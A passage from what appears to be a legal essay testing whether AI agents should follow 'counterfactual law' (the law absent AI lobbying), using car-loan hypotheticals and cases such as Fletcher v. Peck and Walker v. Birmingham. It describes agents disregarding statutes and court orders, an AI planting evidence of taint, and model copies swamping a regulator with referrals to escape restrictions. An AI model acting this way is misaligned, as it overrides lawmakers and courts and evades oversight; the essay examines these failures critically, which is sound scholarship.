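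The reply is much stronger if the legislature issues the instruction instead of the agency. Suppose an act provides that AI systems deciding heating claims must ignore any change in the income limit that AI lobbying produced. Enacted law then requires the system to refuse the cook, so official action no longer departs from the statute, but only because the legislature has made a new law. The cook could still complain that she cannot find out which limit applies to her, and that a human caseworker would have paid her. She would be right about both, but these complaints concern publicity, knowability and equal treatment, not congruence. If the act also listed the figure of $1,600, most of the first complaint would go too. The legislature would then have set two income limits, which would be a strange policy, but one that people could read and vote against.

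### Orders that cannot both be obeyed

Case 3 tests Fuller's bans on contradictory rules and impossible demands. A privacy statute forbids the lender from telling the co-signer about a missed payment, but counterfactual law requires the lender to do so within five days. Anyone bound by both has no lawful option on day five.

Neither law is contradictory by itself, so the problem depends on who is bound by which law. An agent that follows only counterfactual law is clearly required to tell the co-signer. The lender faces the problem, because it is bound by enacted law and its agent has just broken that law. If the lender chose such an agent freely, it can replace the agent. If the state required the lender to use one, enacted law contradicts itself, since one act forbids the disclosure and another requires the lender to use an agent that will make it.

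Such contradictions do occur. Fuller discusses a US food and drug statute in which one section let inspectors enter a factory only with the owner's permission and another made it a crime to refuse them. In 1952 the Supreme Court declined to uphold a conviction under it. A court can deal with such a case because both provisions are law and it has authority to interpret both, but it has no authority to interpret the law as it would have stood in a history that never happened.

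Here too, the agent's role changes who suffers. Suppose the AI works for the financial regulator and inspects lenders under counterfactual law. A human lender obeys the privacy statute and tells nobody, and the AI fines her for failing to notify the co-signer. Notifying him would have broken the statute and allowed the borrower to sue her. Like Rex's subjects when he banned sneezing, she faces demands she cannot meet, even though she did what the legislature told her to do.

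Fuller compares a lawmaker with a teacher to explain why impossible demands are worse in law than elsewhere. A good teacher may ask for more than her pupils can manage and still praise a decent attempt. An official dealing with someone who has failed to do the impossible must either punish him unjustly or ignore the violation, and ignoring it teaches people to take the law lightly. It is unclear whether punishing an AI can be unjust in this sense, but the developer of an agent bound by both laws would face a similar choice. Penalising the agent in training for each unavoidable breach teaches it nothing useful about which act was better, while ignoring those breaches may teach it that some violations don't matter.

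The one-way rule removes the contradiction by putting enacted law first, so the lender's agent keeps quiet about the missed payment and the inspector leaves the human lender alone. But the rule would also give an AI trying to escape a duty a reason to lobby for a ban on performing it. Suppose a lender dislikes having to notify co-signers. If its AI gets the duty repealed, the agent must still send the notices, because enacted law permits them and counterfactual law requires them. If its AI instead gets the legislature to forbid the notices on privacy grounds, enacted law takes priority and the agent must stop.

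## Courts: who decides which law binds the AI

In Case 2, AI lobbying raised the notice period from 30 days to 60, but counterfactual law still requires only 30. The lender has told its agent to take cars as soon as the law allows, so the agent starts repossessing on day 31. A borrower goes to court, and the judge orders the lender to wait the 60 days the statute requires. An ordinary law-following AI would stop repossessing at once.

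An agent that follows only counterfactual law has no reason to stop. The judge made the order because of the 60-day statute. Without AI lobbying, neither the statute nor the order would exist, so L\* contains neither. The agent can wait if the lender tells it to. But if the lender would rather have the car, or forgets to change the instruction, the agent will help the lender commit contempt of court.

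A designer could add an exception for court orders, but the agent would then observe the 60 days only for borrowers who could afford to sue.

### What makes a rule law in a court

The lender's lawyer might tell the judge that 30 days is the real law, because the other 30 came from AI lobbying. H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) helps explain why the judge would reject this argument. Hart argued that a developed legal system rests on a rule of recognition, a shared practice among officials that settles which rules count as law, mostly by testing where they came from. In Hart's simplified British example, whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The rule of recognition itself exists because judges and other officials use it and think they ought to, so no legislature has to enact it.

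The 60-day period satisfies the test because the legislature enacted it. The 30-day period also satisfied the test until the amendment replaced it. A 21-day period that the legislature would have chosen in other circumstances has never satisfied the test. The test does not depend on who persuaded the members to vote as they did.

Counterfactual law could still reach a court indirectly. A judge hearing a contract dispute may apply French law because her own country's law requires it, and a legislature could similarly direct judges to apply L\* to AI agents. Kolt and colleagues raise the related question of who has the authority to decide which jurisdiction's law an AI system follows when it works across borders. Their candidates are legislators, courts, developers and users. A developer that chose French law would at least be choosing a system with courts that could correct the developer's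 mistakes about that law.

### Statutes obtained by improper means

Other litigants have asked courts to ignore a statute because of how it came about, though not because an AI influenced it. In *Field v. Clark*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1892, the Chicago firm Marshall Field & Co. and two other importers wanted refunds of duties they had paid under a new tariff act. They argued that the act had never become law because President Benjamin Harrison had signed a different text from the one Congress passed. According to the journals of both houses, Congress had passed a bill with a section 30, which gave tobacco dealers a tax rebate. That section was missing from the enrolled bill, the official final copy that the Speaker of the House, the Vice-President and Harrison signed.

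The Court agreed that a bill Congress has not passed is not law, whoever signs it. But it refused to consult the journals. It held that once the presiding officers have signed a bill and the president has approved it, the signed copy is conclusive proof that Congress passed it. Lawyers call this the enrolled-bill rule. The Court thought it owed respect to the assurance of two equal branches of government, and it considered a conspiracy among presiding officers and clerks too remote to worry about. It worried more about letting anyone use old records to attack a statute. It quoted a New Jersey judge who had warned that clerks compile journals in a hurry, and that anyone with access to them could destroy a law by altering a few lines. A Mississippi court had added that every justice of the peace would have to conduct these inquiries too.

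The importers had a much better argument than the lender has, because they could point to a difference between two texts. Nobody disputes that the legislature passed the 60-day period, and the lender objects only to members' reasons for voting for it.

The House of Lords case *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974) comes closer to that complaint, because the claimant alleged that the Board, a public body, had fraudulently concealed facts from Parliament. About a hundred of the private Acts that authorised railways before 1845 provided that if a line closed, its land would go to the owners of the adjoining land. When many lines were about to close, the Board promoted a bill to abolish these rights, and Parliament passed it in 1968. George Pickin, who was interested in preserving railways, bought a landowner's interest in a closed stretch of track in Somerset for ten shillings so that he could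 challenge the Board. He asked the court to disregard the section that abolished the rights or, failing that, to make the Board hold in trust for him whatever it had gained from the section.

His second request comes closest of any in these cases to counterfactual law, because it would have left the Act in force and taken away only what the alleged deceiver had gained. In *Pickin v British Railways Board*, the Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to let either request go to trial. Lord Reid said that proving the fraud would mean investigating how Parliament had done its work, which was not the courts' business. Lord Simon added that Parliament would probably want to hold its own inquiry, and that it would be unthinkable to have two inquiries at once that might reach different conclusions. Mr Justice Willes had taken the same view a century earlier in *Lee v Bude and Torrington Junction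 Railway Co*. He said that if someone obtains an Act improperly, the legislature can repeal it, but the courts must obey it until then.

Some courts are less strict. A footnote in *Field v. Clark* lists Illinois, Michigan, Ohio and more than a dozen other states whose courts checked the signed act against the legislature's journals, often because of provisions in their constitutions. Applying a constitutional ban on racial discrimination, the Supreme Court examined the motives behind a law in *Hunter v. Underwood*. A legal system can evidently survive some inquiries like these, but in each example a court made the inquiry, under a rule that gave it the power to do so.

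The New Jersey judge's fear of tampering also seems more serious when an AI benefits from the tampering. Under L\*, an AI with a reason to escape a statute would only have to plant evidence that AI lobbying had produced the statute.

### A judgment obtained by fraud

Courts are more willing to undo their own decisions. One example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944). In 1926, Hartford-Empire was trying to patent a way of feeding molten glass into moulds, and the Patent Office was resisting. Hartford's officials and lawyers arranged a trade-journal article praising the device and got William Clarke, the president of a glassworkers' union, to sign it as his own. The Patent Office granted the patent in 1928. Hartford then sued a rival, Hazel-Atlas, for infringement, and in 1932 an appeals court quoted the article at length and ruled for Hartford.

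Hazel had heard that one of Hartford's lawyers was the real author. It sent an investigator to Clarke, who insisted that he had written every word. Hazel gave up, paid Hartford $1 million and took a licence. Hartford paid Clarke $8,000. Proof emerged only in 1941, from files and testimony at a government antitrust trial against Hartford.

The Supreme Court ordered the appeals court to set its judgment aside. It declined to estimate how much the article had influenced the judges, because it thought nobody could do so accurately. Hartford had gone to considerable trouble to use the article, so it could not argue that the article made no difference. Even if everything in the article was true, that would not help Hartford, because it should have presented the article openly as its own argument.

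A designer could copy this reasoning. If a model sends legislators forged letters from borrowers, a tribunal could presume that the letters worked without asking how five wavering members would otherwise have voted. This presumption can only be applied against a wrongdoer, so it would not help if a model had a slant that nobody had noticed.

All the justices condemned the fraud, but they disagreed about procedure. Hugo Black's majority opinion described the issue as "not whether relief can be granted, but which court can grant it". Owen Roberts, in dissent, wanted Hazel to bring a new suit in the trial court, where witnesses could testify in person. Nobody suggested that Hazel could have decided for itself in 1932 that the judgment was worthless and kept using the machines, even though its suspicions were correct and it took 12 years to get the judgment lifted.

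### Obeying an order until a court lifts it

Hazel lost money by obeying, but the civil rights marchers in Birmingham, Alabama, would have had to give up their protest. The Federal Judicial Center's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* recounts that activists asked for a permit to march in April 1963. Eugene "Bull" Connor, the city's public safety commissioner, refused and said he would "picket you over to the City Jail". City officials then got a state judge to issue an injunction against demonstrations without first hearing from the activists. Martin Luther King Jr. and others defied it and marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. They later argued that the injunction violated the First Amendment. The judge refused to consider this argument because they had not raised it before marching, and he sentenced them to five days in jail and a $50 fine.

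The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1967 by five votes to four. Potter Stewart's majority opinion accepted that the injunction might be unconstitutional, but held that people must obey an injunction until a court lifts it, and cannot break it first and challenge it later. The Berkman Klein Center's *Critical Legal Readings of Walker v. Birmingham* quotes his reason that "no man can be judge in his own case", and notes that he left room for an exception when an injunction is "transparently invalid". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Walker v. City of Birmingham*, the majority thought the marchers could have applied to the full city commission, sued over the permit ordinance, or used the two days before the march to ask the judge to change the injunction.

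Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that people commonly break a statute to test it in court, and that the city had used a judge to shield an unconstitutional ordinance from such a test. William Douglas argued that the occasion for the protest would have passed by the time the courts ruled. Events in Albany, Georgia, supported his argument. King's movement there had obeyed a similar order while challenging it, and lost momentum during the wait. The Court struck down the Birmingham ordinance in 1969. Karst (1986), in *Walker v. Birmingham*, describes the rule about injunctions as much criticised but still the Court's doctrine.

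The dissents are persuasive about Birmingham, but they offer very little support for the lender's agent. A lender loses some money by waiting until day 60, but the marchers could not hold a Good Friday march after Good Friday. The marchers also relied on the First Amendment, which courts recognise as law of the highest rank, while the agent relies on a rule that no court recognises, so it could not win on appeal. And the dissenters wanted a judge to hear the marchers' argument after the march; they did not say that the marchers' own reading of the Constitution should be final.

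Warren's remark about testing statutes probably does not justify taking one car on day 31 so that a court can decide whether the 60-day period binds the agent. A test case needs an argument that a court could accept, and the reasoning in *Field v. Clark* and *Pickin* makes it unlikely that the agent has one. An agent that handles thousands of loans would also be testing the statute on thousands of borrowers.

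### A tainted law and the authority to ignore it

Whether a law is tainted is a separate question from who may act on the taint. Hazel was right about the article, but that did not entitle it to ignore the judgment. Lord Radcliffe drew the same distinction in *Smith (Kathleen Rose) v East Elloe Rural District Council*, a 1956 case about a compulsory purchase order. He said that even an order made in bad faith "bears no brand of invalidity on its forehead" and remains effective until someone persuades a court to quash it. Hart made a similar point about games. A player can keep his own score, but the official scorer's count decides who has won, even if it is mistaken.

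Whoever applies counterfactual law decides both questions. Once the agent concludes that AI lobbying produced the 60-day period, it no longer has to follow that period. This gives the agent a lot of power on the basis of such an uncertain estimate.

It also defeats the remedy that Willes and the Lords had in mind. They could leave a bad Act in force because Parliament could repeal it. Legislatures do sometimes correct such mistakes. The importers' lawyers in *Field v. Clark*, for example, said that Congress had enacted the lost tobacco rebate as a separate law at its next session. But suppose the legislature discovers that AI agents are ignoring the 60-day period and passes an act ordering them to observe it. In the nearest history without AI lobbying, the period is still 30 days, so an agent that takes a car on day 31 breaks no law and nobody has a reason to pass the new act. L\* therefore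 does not contain that act, and the agent ignores it too.

Even a silent baseline would leave out the new act, because the agents' behaviour is objectionable only if the lobbying succeeded. When a judge misreads a statute, the legislature can pass a clearer one, but it could correct this agent only by ordering the developer or owner, who still have to obey enacted law, to retrain it or switch it off.

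### The one-way rule in the four cases

Under the one-way rule, L\* can only add restrictions to enacted law, so the agent has to obey court orders and corrective acts. If the agent decides that a statute is tainted, it may have to be more careful, but that decision never excuses it from a legal obligation.

| Case | Enacted law | Counterfactual law | The agent under the one-way rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
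| 1 (stricter) | Lender may repossess after 10 days | Lender may repossess after 30 days | Waits 30 days and obeys both |
| 2 (laxer) | Lender may repossess after 60 days | Lender may repossess after 30 days | Waits 60 days and obeys both |
| 3 (incompatible) | Lender may tell only the borrower about a missed payment | Lender must tell the co-signer within five days | Tells only the borrower and breaks counterfactual law |
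| 4 (status) | Lender owns the car from the moment of default | Borrower owns the car until a court orders otherwise | Has no workable answer |

A court would have no objection in Case 1 or Case 2. In Case 1, the rule also stops a borrower's agent from helping her obstruct a lawful repossession. In Case 3, enacted law prevails, and a court will enforce it.

The rule fails in Case 4 because ownership is not a restriction. Suppose the lender tells its agent to sell a car that it acquired when the borrower defaulted. Under L\* the car still belongs to the borrower, so the agent refuses to sell it until the lender gets a court order transferring ownership. But real courts no longer issue such orders, because the lender already owns the car, so the agent never sells it.

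A similar deadlock arises with the vehicle registrar, because L\* adds a required signature from someone who in reality is a private citizen and might commit an offence by signing as registrar.

A designer could exclude status from L\*, so that enacted law alone determined who owns what and who holds which office. But AI lobbying over property and appointments, which are among the things most worth lobbying for, would then take full effect.

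### What the one-way rule costs

The lender loses permissions that the legislature gave it. If a repossessed car loses $15 in value each day and the lender repossesses 1,000 cars a year, 20 extra days per car cost it $300,000 a year. A competitor that uses human debt collectors avoids this loss. If the baseline removes the influence of every AI system, the lender bears the loss even if it opposed the lobbying.

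The legislature also loses the power to free AI agents from an old restriction if the repeal would have failed without AI influence, though it can still impose new duties on them whenever it likes. Even an act that said "AI agents may repossess after 10 days" would not lift an old 30-day wait, because an agent could obey the act and still wait 30 days. As AI did more of the drafting, restrictions on agents would accumulate, because every new one would bind them and fewer of the old ones would lapse.

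The legislature could get round this by writing "must" instead of "may". Private parties could try the same thing by contract. For example, the lender might promise its investors that it will repossess every car on day 10. If the agent treats a breach of contract as a breach of the law, enacted law now requires what L\* forbids, and the agent takes the car. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on criminal, constitutional and tort law, so a designer who followed them could close this gap by leaving contracts out.

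The agent also still has to estimate L\*, which is difficult, but its mistakes do less damage than under the unrestricted rule. If it wrongly concludes that the legislature would have allowed repossession after five days, it still has to wait the 10 days that enacted law requires.

### Referring the question to a court or regulator

Alternatively, the agent could follow only enacted law and, if it suspects that its own influence has tainted a law, report this to a body with authority to act. O'Keefe and colleagues already expect law-following agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard cases. Referral would leave the decision to a public body.

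Under present law, a court is probably the wrong body to decide which law binds the AI. British judges would follow *Pickin* and decline to ask why legislators voted for a statute, and American judges would usually be just as reluctant. A legislature could instead give a regulator the power to suspend a new permission for AI agents while it investigates. The suspension would be part of enacted law, so an ordinary law-following AI would obey it without working out what L\* required.

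A regulator could also get better evidence than the agent could. Clarke told Hazel's investigator that he would show his files only under subpoena, and the proof came out because the government later brought its own case. The lender's agent can read the public record and whatever the lender gives it, but a regulator with the right powers could demand the trade association's lobbying logs.

Douglas's complaint about delay has some force here. Suppose the regulator takes six months to decide Case 1, and the lender meanwhile repossesses 100 cars a month between day 10 and day 30. By then, 600 borrowers will have lost up to 20 days in which they might have caught up with their payments. A ruling in their favour would come too late for most of them.

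The one-way rule is good at preventing this kind of harm, and a designer could use it as a temporary measure. The agent would refer the amendment to the regulator, wait the full 30 days before each repossession until the regulator decided, and then follow the decision. If the regulator had to decide within 90 days, the delay would cost the lender about $74,000 once, instead of $300,000 every year. The legislature could overrule the regulator, and the agent would obey.

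The designer would have to decide what happens to the temporary restriction if the regulator misses the deadline. If the restriction lapses, thousands of copies of a model could escape it by sending the regulator more referrals than it can review. If it continues, the regulator can block any reform by doing nothing. The regulator would also need to take referrals from borrowers, rival lenders and legislators, because an agent can refer only what it suspects. If nobody noticed a slant when one copy of the model drafted the bill, another copy would probably miss it when reading the bill.

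## People who relied on the enacted law

While a regulator decides whether AI lobbying tainted a statute, people go on lending, borrowing and buying cars under it. They rely on the statute by making decisions that will leave them worse off if a different rule turns out to apply. This objection is separate from the complaint that the other rule is not public or is hard to know, because someone who has already signed a contract can lose money even if that rule becomes public and clear the next day.

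### Who loses in the four cases

In Case 1 the statute requires 10 days' notice before repossession and counterfactual law requires 30. Each car loses $15 in value per day, so the shorter period saves the lender $300 on each car it repossesses. If one loan in 20 ends in repossession, the saving averages $15 per loan, and the lender cuts the price of each loan by that amount. If its agent then waits 30 days, the lender has given the discount without getting the saving. The lender's complaint is fairly weak, because it chose the agent and knew what rule the agent followed. An investment fund that later bought the loans, and used the statute to value them, has a better complaint.

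In Case 2, the statute gives the borrower 60 days to catch up on a missed payment, while counterfactual law gives her only 30. She misses a payment, expects a bonus on day 45, and spends $2,000 on a new transmission because she plans to catch up and keep the car. The agent repossesses the car on day 31. She can sue and would probably win, but by then the lender may have sold the car.

In Case 3, the borrower can afford either her rent or her car payment this month. She skips the car payment because a privacy statute forbids the lender to tell anyone else that she missed it. On day five the agent tells the co-signer, who is also her boss. Money won't repair this harm, because no court can make him forget about the missed payment.

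The person who loses out in Case 4 may have had no part in the loan. Suppose a delivery driver buys a repossessed car from the lender, which came to own it under enacted law when the borrower defaulted. Under L\*, the car still belongs to the borrower. An insurer's agent that follows L\* may therefore refuse to insure the car for the driver, and a bank's agent may refuse to accept it as security.

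The one-way rule protects the borrower in Cases 2 and 3, because the agent must always obey enacted law. It doesn't protect the investment fund in Case 1, and it doesn't help the driver, because the rule doesn't work for questions of ownership.

### How much doubt a plan can survive

The borrower with the broken transmission doesn't need certainty that the agent will follow the statute. Suppose the repair is worth $3,000 to her if she keeps the car. In hundreds of dollars, she gains 10 if the agent follows enacted law and loses 20 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the agent diverges from enacted law, her expected gain is

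10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p,

which is positive only while p is below one third. In general, relying on the statute pays while p is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L here is the loss. Someone who stands to lose nine times what she might gain should stop relying on the statute once p reaches 10%.

Most plans depend on more than one rule. If the borrower's plan depends on eight rules, each with an independent 5% chance that the agent follows something else, the chance of at least one divergence is

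1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34.

If any single divergence would ruin the plan, the repair is no longer worth making, although each rule taken alone is 95% safe.

A defender could answer that p was never zero, since legislatures amend statutes, judges misread them and human lenders break them, yet people still make plans. That is true, and because AI has influenced few statutes so far, L\* would add very little to the risk today. But it would add more as AI's share of lawmaking grew. People can also insure against some of the ordinary risks, or sue when a lender breaks the law, whereas the lender in Case 1 has nobody to sue except perhaps the company that sold it the agent.

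### A standard that several people can act on

The borrower's calculation leaves out the other people who use the same law. A 2012 model by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, one of Kolt's co-authors, and the political scientist Barry Weingast explains why they matter. As the International Center for Law & Economics' *What Is Law?* summarises the model, a legal order does not need a central enforcement agency, because people can enforce rules themselves if a shared institution tells them all what counts as a violation.

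The model has one seller and two buyers, who trade repeatedly. The seller sometimes has a chance to cut costs in a way that ruins the goods for one buyer. A boycott by that buyer alone is too weak to deter this, but a boycott by both would work. Each buyer has their own idea of what counts as cheating, which neither the seller nor the other buyer can discover. So the buyers cannot coordinate until some institution, such as a court or a merchants' guild, publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. The institution has no power to punish anyone. Hadfield and Weingast call the shared classification a common logic.

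Boycotting costs buyers money, so they also need a reason to take part, particularly when the seller has cheated the other buyer. Suppose a buyer earns $200 a month from a seller who cheats freely and would earn $300 from one who never did. A one-month boycott costs the buyer $200, which the buyer recovers after two months of honest dealing. If the common logic covers only half of what that buyer regards as cheating, the gain is $50 a month and recovery takes four months. A buyer who fails to boycott shows the others that the common logic is no longer worth supporting. In the model, one such failure ends cooperation, and the seller goes back to cheating.

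Hadfield and Weingast argue that people can punish together only if the common logic is general, stable and clear, which covers several of Fuller's principles. It also has to be unique, so that everyone consults the same one. They derive these requirements from this need to coordinate, not from fairness to the person punished.

Counterfactual law (L\*) would introduce a second standard alongside the enacted law. Suppose two car dealers send customers to the lender and want it to treat those customers lawfully. The lender's agent takes a car on day 31, although the statute requires a 60-day wait. The first dealer reads the statute and stops sending customers. The second dealer leaves such decisions to an AI agent, which follows L\*, finds no violation and keeps sending them. The first dealer bears the burden of a boycott that did not work, and may conclude that the second no longer cares about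 the law.

Applying the model to counterfactual law goes beyond the original, which has no courts or police. A borrower with a good lawyer can go to court instead of relying on the dealers. Hadfield and Weingast also prove only that a clear and unique standard is sufficient for cooperation, and they expect cooperation could survive some ambiguity, though perhaps not much. The model is most relevant to the large amount of everyday enforcement that never reaches a court, such as refusing to deal with a firm that cheats.

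### The Yazoo land sale

The delivery driver's difficulty has a close precedent in a land sale by a bribed legislature. In the 1790s Georgia claimed land as far west as the Mississippi River. In January 1795 it passed an act selling some 35 million acres, in what are now Alabama and Mississippi, to four companies. Levy, in *Fletcher v. Peck*, puts the price at a penny and a half an acre and reports that the companies had bribed every voting member of the legislature but one. According to the pleadings in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the promoters had promised members a share of the land if the bill passed.

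The next legislature declared the sale void in February 1796. It ordered officials to remove the sale from the public records and barred Georgia's courts from accepting it as proof of title. Buyers could get a refund if their money was still in the treasury and they asked for it within eight months.

By then one company had sold a tract to James Greenleaf, in August 1795, and he had sold it on in September. Two weeks after the repeal, another buyer bought 500,000 acres of it, and John Peck acquired an interest in that land in 1800. In 1803 Peck sold 15,000 acres to Robert Fletcher for $3,000, or 20 cents an acre, about 13 times the original price. In the deed, Peck promised that Georgia had had the right to sell the land and that no later act had impaired the title. Fletcher sued him for breaking those promises. The two men were probably cooperating to get a ruling on the repeal, according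 to a history of the case also titled *Fletcher v. Peck*.

Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, declined to treat the 1795 act as void. He thought a court should not investigate a legislature's corruption in a private dispute over a deed. He also doubted that judges could say how much corruption would be enough to void an act, including whether it would take bribery or just undue influence, and whether a majority of the members had to be affected. A tribunal looking for AI influence would have to answer the same questions.

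When a court finds that someone obtained property by fraud, it cancels the sale between the original parties but protects a person who later paid for the property without knowing about the fraud. Marshall reasoned that without this rule no title would be safe, because any buyer might lose his land over a crime committed before he bought it. Georgia had acted as judge in its own case, and he thought it should at least have treated the later buyers by the rule a court would have applied.

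Marshall also considered the argument that any legislature may repeal what an earlier one passed. He accepted this for general legislation, but not where people had already acquired property under the law. "The past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power," he wrote. The Court held that Georgia could not take the land back from an innocent purchaser, either on general principles or because the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Fletcher's title was therefore good, which meant that Peck had kept his promises and Fletcher lost his suit.

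This reasoning fits the delivery driver's case almost exactly. He paid for a car that enacted law allowed the lender to sell, and he had nothing to do with the lobbying. The reasoning helps the lender much less. Marshall said that proof of bribery would have justified cancelling the sale for the guilty parties, so a lender whose trade association sent legislators forged letters could not expect his sympathy. The case also gives no one a right to keep the 10-day period for next year's loans, because that period is general legislation, which a legislature may always repeal.

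### Who paid for the buyers' protection

The innocence that Marshall protected was partly a technicality. Peck's formal answer denied that he or the other owners had known of the bribes before Greenleaf bought the land in 1795. But Peck acquired his interest more than four years after a public statute had called the sale fraudulent, and the promise about later acts in his deed to Fletcher suggests that both men knew of the risk. Courts often let a later buyer benefit from an earlier buyer's innocence, because otherwise the innocent owner would have nobody to sell to, but here the rule protected people who had gambled on a disputed title.

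The rule also encourages quick resale. The company sold to Greenleaf within eight months, and after that an innocent man held the land and the promoters had his money. In 1814 Congress paid $5 million to acquire the territory and settle the private claims, roughly ten times what the four companies had agreed to pay Georgia. A lender that expected a finding of AI influence would have the same reason to sell its repossessed cars or its loans quickly.

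The most serious objection concerns the Native nations whose land it was. Peck's deed described the land as subject to the "Indian title", which Georgia had not extinguished. The majority said that courts must respect this title until it was lawfully extinguished, but held that Georgia could still own and sell the land. Justice William Johnson disagreed, because he thought Georgia had sold land it did not own. He wrote that the nations west of Georgia kept a limited sovereignty and absolute ownership of their soil, and that innumerable treaties acknowledged them as independent peoples. In his view, Georgia had at most held an exclusive right to buy the land if its owners chose to sell, and even that right had largely passed to the United States.

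No Native nation was a party to the case. The Court considered at length what a New Hampshire investor could expect from a deed, but gave little attention to what the people living on the land could expect from a treaty. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, such an order can be stable because the common logic has to serve only those whose help is needed to enforce it. They note that it could ignore wrongs against a peasant if the elite could enforce it without him. Protecting reliance on enacted law can therefore be unfair, because it favours people whom that law already recognises.

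### When the discovery comes years later

In *Fletcher* the repeal came 13 months after the sale. AI influence could take much longer to discover, especially if it was a slant that nobody noticed.

Suppose the 10-day amendment has been in force for five years when investigators obtain the trade association's logs and conclude that AI lobbying decided the vote. L\* depends on what would have happened, not on what anyone knew, so it has required 30 days throughout those five years. If the lender's agent took 1,000 cars a year before day 30, it has violated L\* 5,000 times, though it and everyone else believed each repossession was lawful.

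The borrowers still can't sue, because the repossessions were lawful under the statute. But the finding may affect what AI agents do. If L\* requires a lender to compensate people whose cars it takes too early, an agent that prepares the lender's accounts might insist on recording a debt to 5,000 borrowers. The lender's human auditor, who works from enacted law, would find no such debt.

A defender of L\* could point out that a judge's interpretation of a statute also normally covers conduct that took place before the judgment. But the parties could read the statute beforehand and get advice about how a court might interpret it, while in the lender's case the decisive evidence was in private logs. Fuller accepted retroactive laws as an occasional cure for an earlier mistake, such as the missing marriage stamps. Here the retroactive change would instead create violations where nobody had seen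 any.

The finding might not be final either. Johnson, who agreed that Georgia could not take back its own grant, imagined the party behind the 1795 sale returning to power and declaring that it had been pure and its successors corrupt. A second inquiry could decide that the lobbying had made no difference, and the 5,000 violations would no longer count as violations.

### Manitoba's invalid statutes

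The Supreme Court of Canada once dealt with a much larger mistake of this kind. The Manitoba Act of 1870, which is part of Canada's constitution, required the province to print and publish its laws in both English and French. In 1890 the legislature made English the only official language. Pue (2012), in *Reference re*, recounts that county courts ruled this unconstitutional in 1892, 1909 and 1976. The province ignored these rulings, though it had not appealed the one in 1892. The Supreme Court agreed with the county courts in 1979, and in 1984 the federal government asked it about the legal status of all the laws passed only in English.

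The judges unanimously answered that the laws were invalid and always had been. Taken literally, that would have wiped out nearly a century of legislation. Courts, school boards and local governments would have lost their authority. The legislature's own authority would have been in doubt, because invalid statutes had set its number of seats and given women the vote. The Court thought the rule of law requires a province to have an actual body of law, as well as a government that obeys the constitution.

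In the *Manitoba Language Rights Reference* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada treated Manitoba's invalid statutes as valid for the minimum time needed to translate, re-enact, print and publish them. It also protected rights and obligations that people had already acquired. It relied partly on necessity and partly on the de facto doctrine, which protects people who dealt in good faith with officials who only appeared to hold lawful authority.

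The minimum time turned out to be years. The Government of Manitoba's *The Re-enacted Statutes of Manitoba, 1987 Act* (1987) records that a later court order gave the province until the end of 1988 for its main collection of statutes. The docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference* shows that in April 1992, seven years after the judgment, the parties agreed to extend the temporary validity of some acts again, to July.

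If a court will protect people who relied on unconstitutional statutes, it is difficult to see why an AI should disregard people's reliance on a valid statute that passed because of AI lobbying. But the comparison is limited. Manitoba could cure the defect by passing the same laws again in two languages, and everybody knew what those laws required in the meantime, whereas L\* changes the content of the rule. L\* also leaves the statute in force for humans, so it would create a legal vacuum only if AI agents were doing most of the work of government.

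### Applying a finding only to future conduct

A designer could borrow the Canadian solution. The agent would follow enacted law until an official body published a finding of AI influence, and would apply that finding only from a stated date. The 5,000 repossessions would then remain lawful for every purpose. The delivery driver would keep his car, and the lender would have time to change its prices.

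"Future conduct" could mean all later repossessions or only those on new loans. Suppose the lender makes five-year loans at a steady rate and borrowers are equally likely to default at any point. When the finding takes effect, many loans priced on the 10-day period will still have years to run. About 2,500 of them will end in repossession, so making the agent wait 30 days on existing loans would cost the lender around $750,000. If the finding covers only new loans, the lender avoids that cost, but its agent will still be repossessing some cars on day 10 almost five years later.

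A rule limited to the future also lets the winners keep what they gained before anyone found out. At $300,000 a year, five years of concealment would be worth $1.5 million to this lender, which gives it a good reason to hide the logs. Marshall's distinction between the promoters and the later buyers suggests making the lender repay its gains if it took part in improper lobbying, while letting the fund and the driver keep what they bought. But a legislature would have to enact that penalty, because a rule about what the agent may do next cannot recover money from its owner.

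This version is clearly better than unrestricted L\* for people who relied on the statute, because the agent now follows enacted law plus a set of published corrections. But it gives up the original idea, since AI influence that nobody discovers still has its full effect.

### People who relied on the earlier law

The people discussed so far planned around the statute that AI helped to pass, but others had planned around the law it replaced. A borrower who signed her loan when the notice period was 30 days may have accepted a higher price in return, or chosen this lender over a cheaper one in a state with a shorter period. AI lobbying then cut the period to 10 days in the middle of her loan. An agent that waits 30 days gives her what she expected when she signed. Similarly, the co-signer in Case 3 may have agreed to guarantee the loan because the law at the time required that he be notified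 of a missed payment.

The usual answer is that nobody is entitled to have the law stay the same. The borrower could have read about the amendment when it passed, while nobody told the fund that the lender's agent would ignore it. But this answer assumes that the legislature changed the law in the ordinary way, and the borrower could say that it didn't, because of the AI lobbying.

People with older expectations also did badly in both historical cases. The treaties with the Native nations came before Peck's deed. French speakers in Manitoba had a constitutional promise from 1870, but had to wait several more years for laws in French so that everyone else could keep using the English ones. Youngs, in *Linguistic wrongs and rights*, describes teachers and students who secretly kept using French after the province made English the only language of instruction in 1916. People come to depend more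 on the law that broke such a promise the longer the government ignores it.

Time has the same effect on car loans. On the day the 10-day amendment takes effect, every outstanding loan was made under the 30-day period. If lenders make five-year loans at a steady rate, that share falls to half after two and a half years and to zero after five. A finding within a few months would mostly protect borrowers who had counted on 30 days. After five years, it would help none of those borrowers and would affect only loans that the lender had priced for a 10-day period.

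## Legitimacy: what remains of the reasons for choosing law

Even if a designer could protect everyone who relied on enacted law, the designer would still have to explain why an AI should obey counterfactual law. The reason for obeying enacted law was that a legislature made the rules, rather than the company that built the AI. No legislature made the parts of counterfactual law that differ from enacted law, so the designer needs another reason for the AI to obey them.

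### Four reasons to prefer law to a company's values

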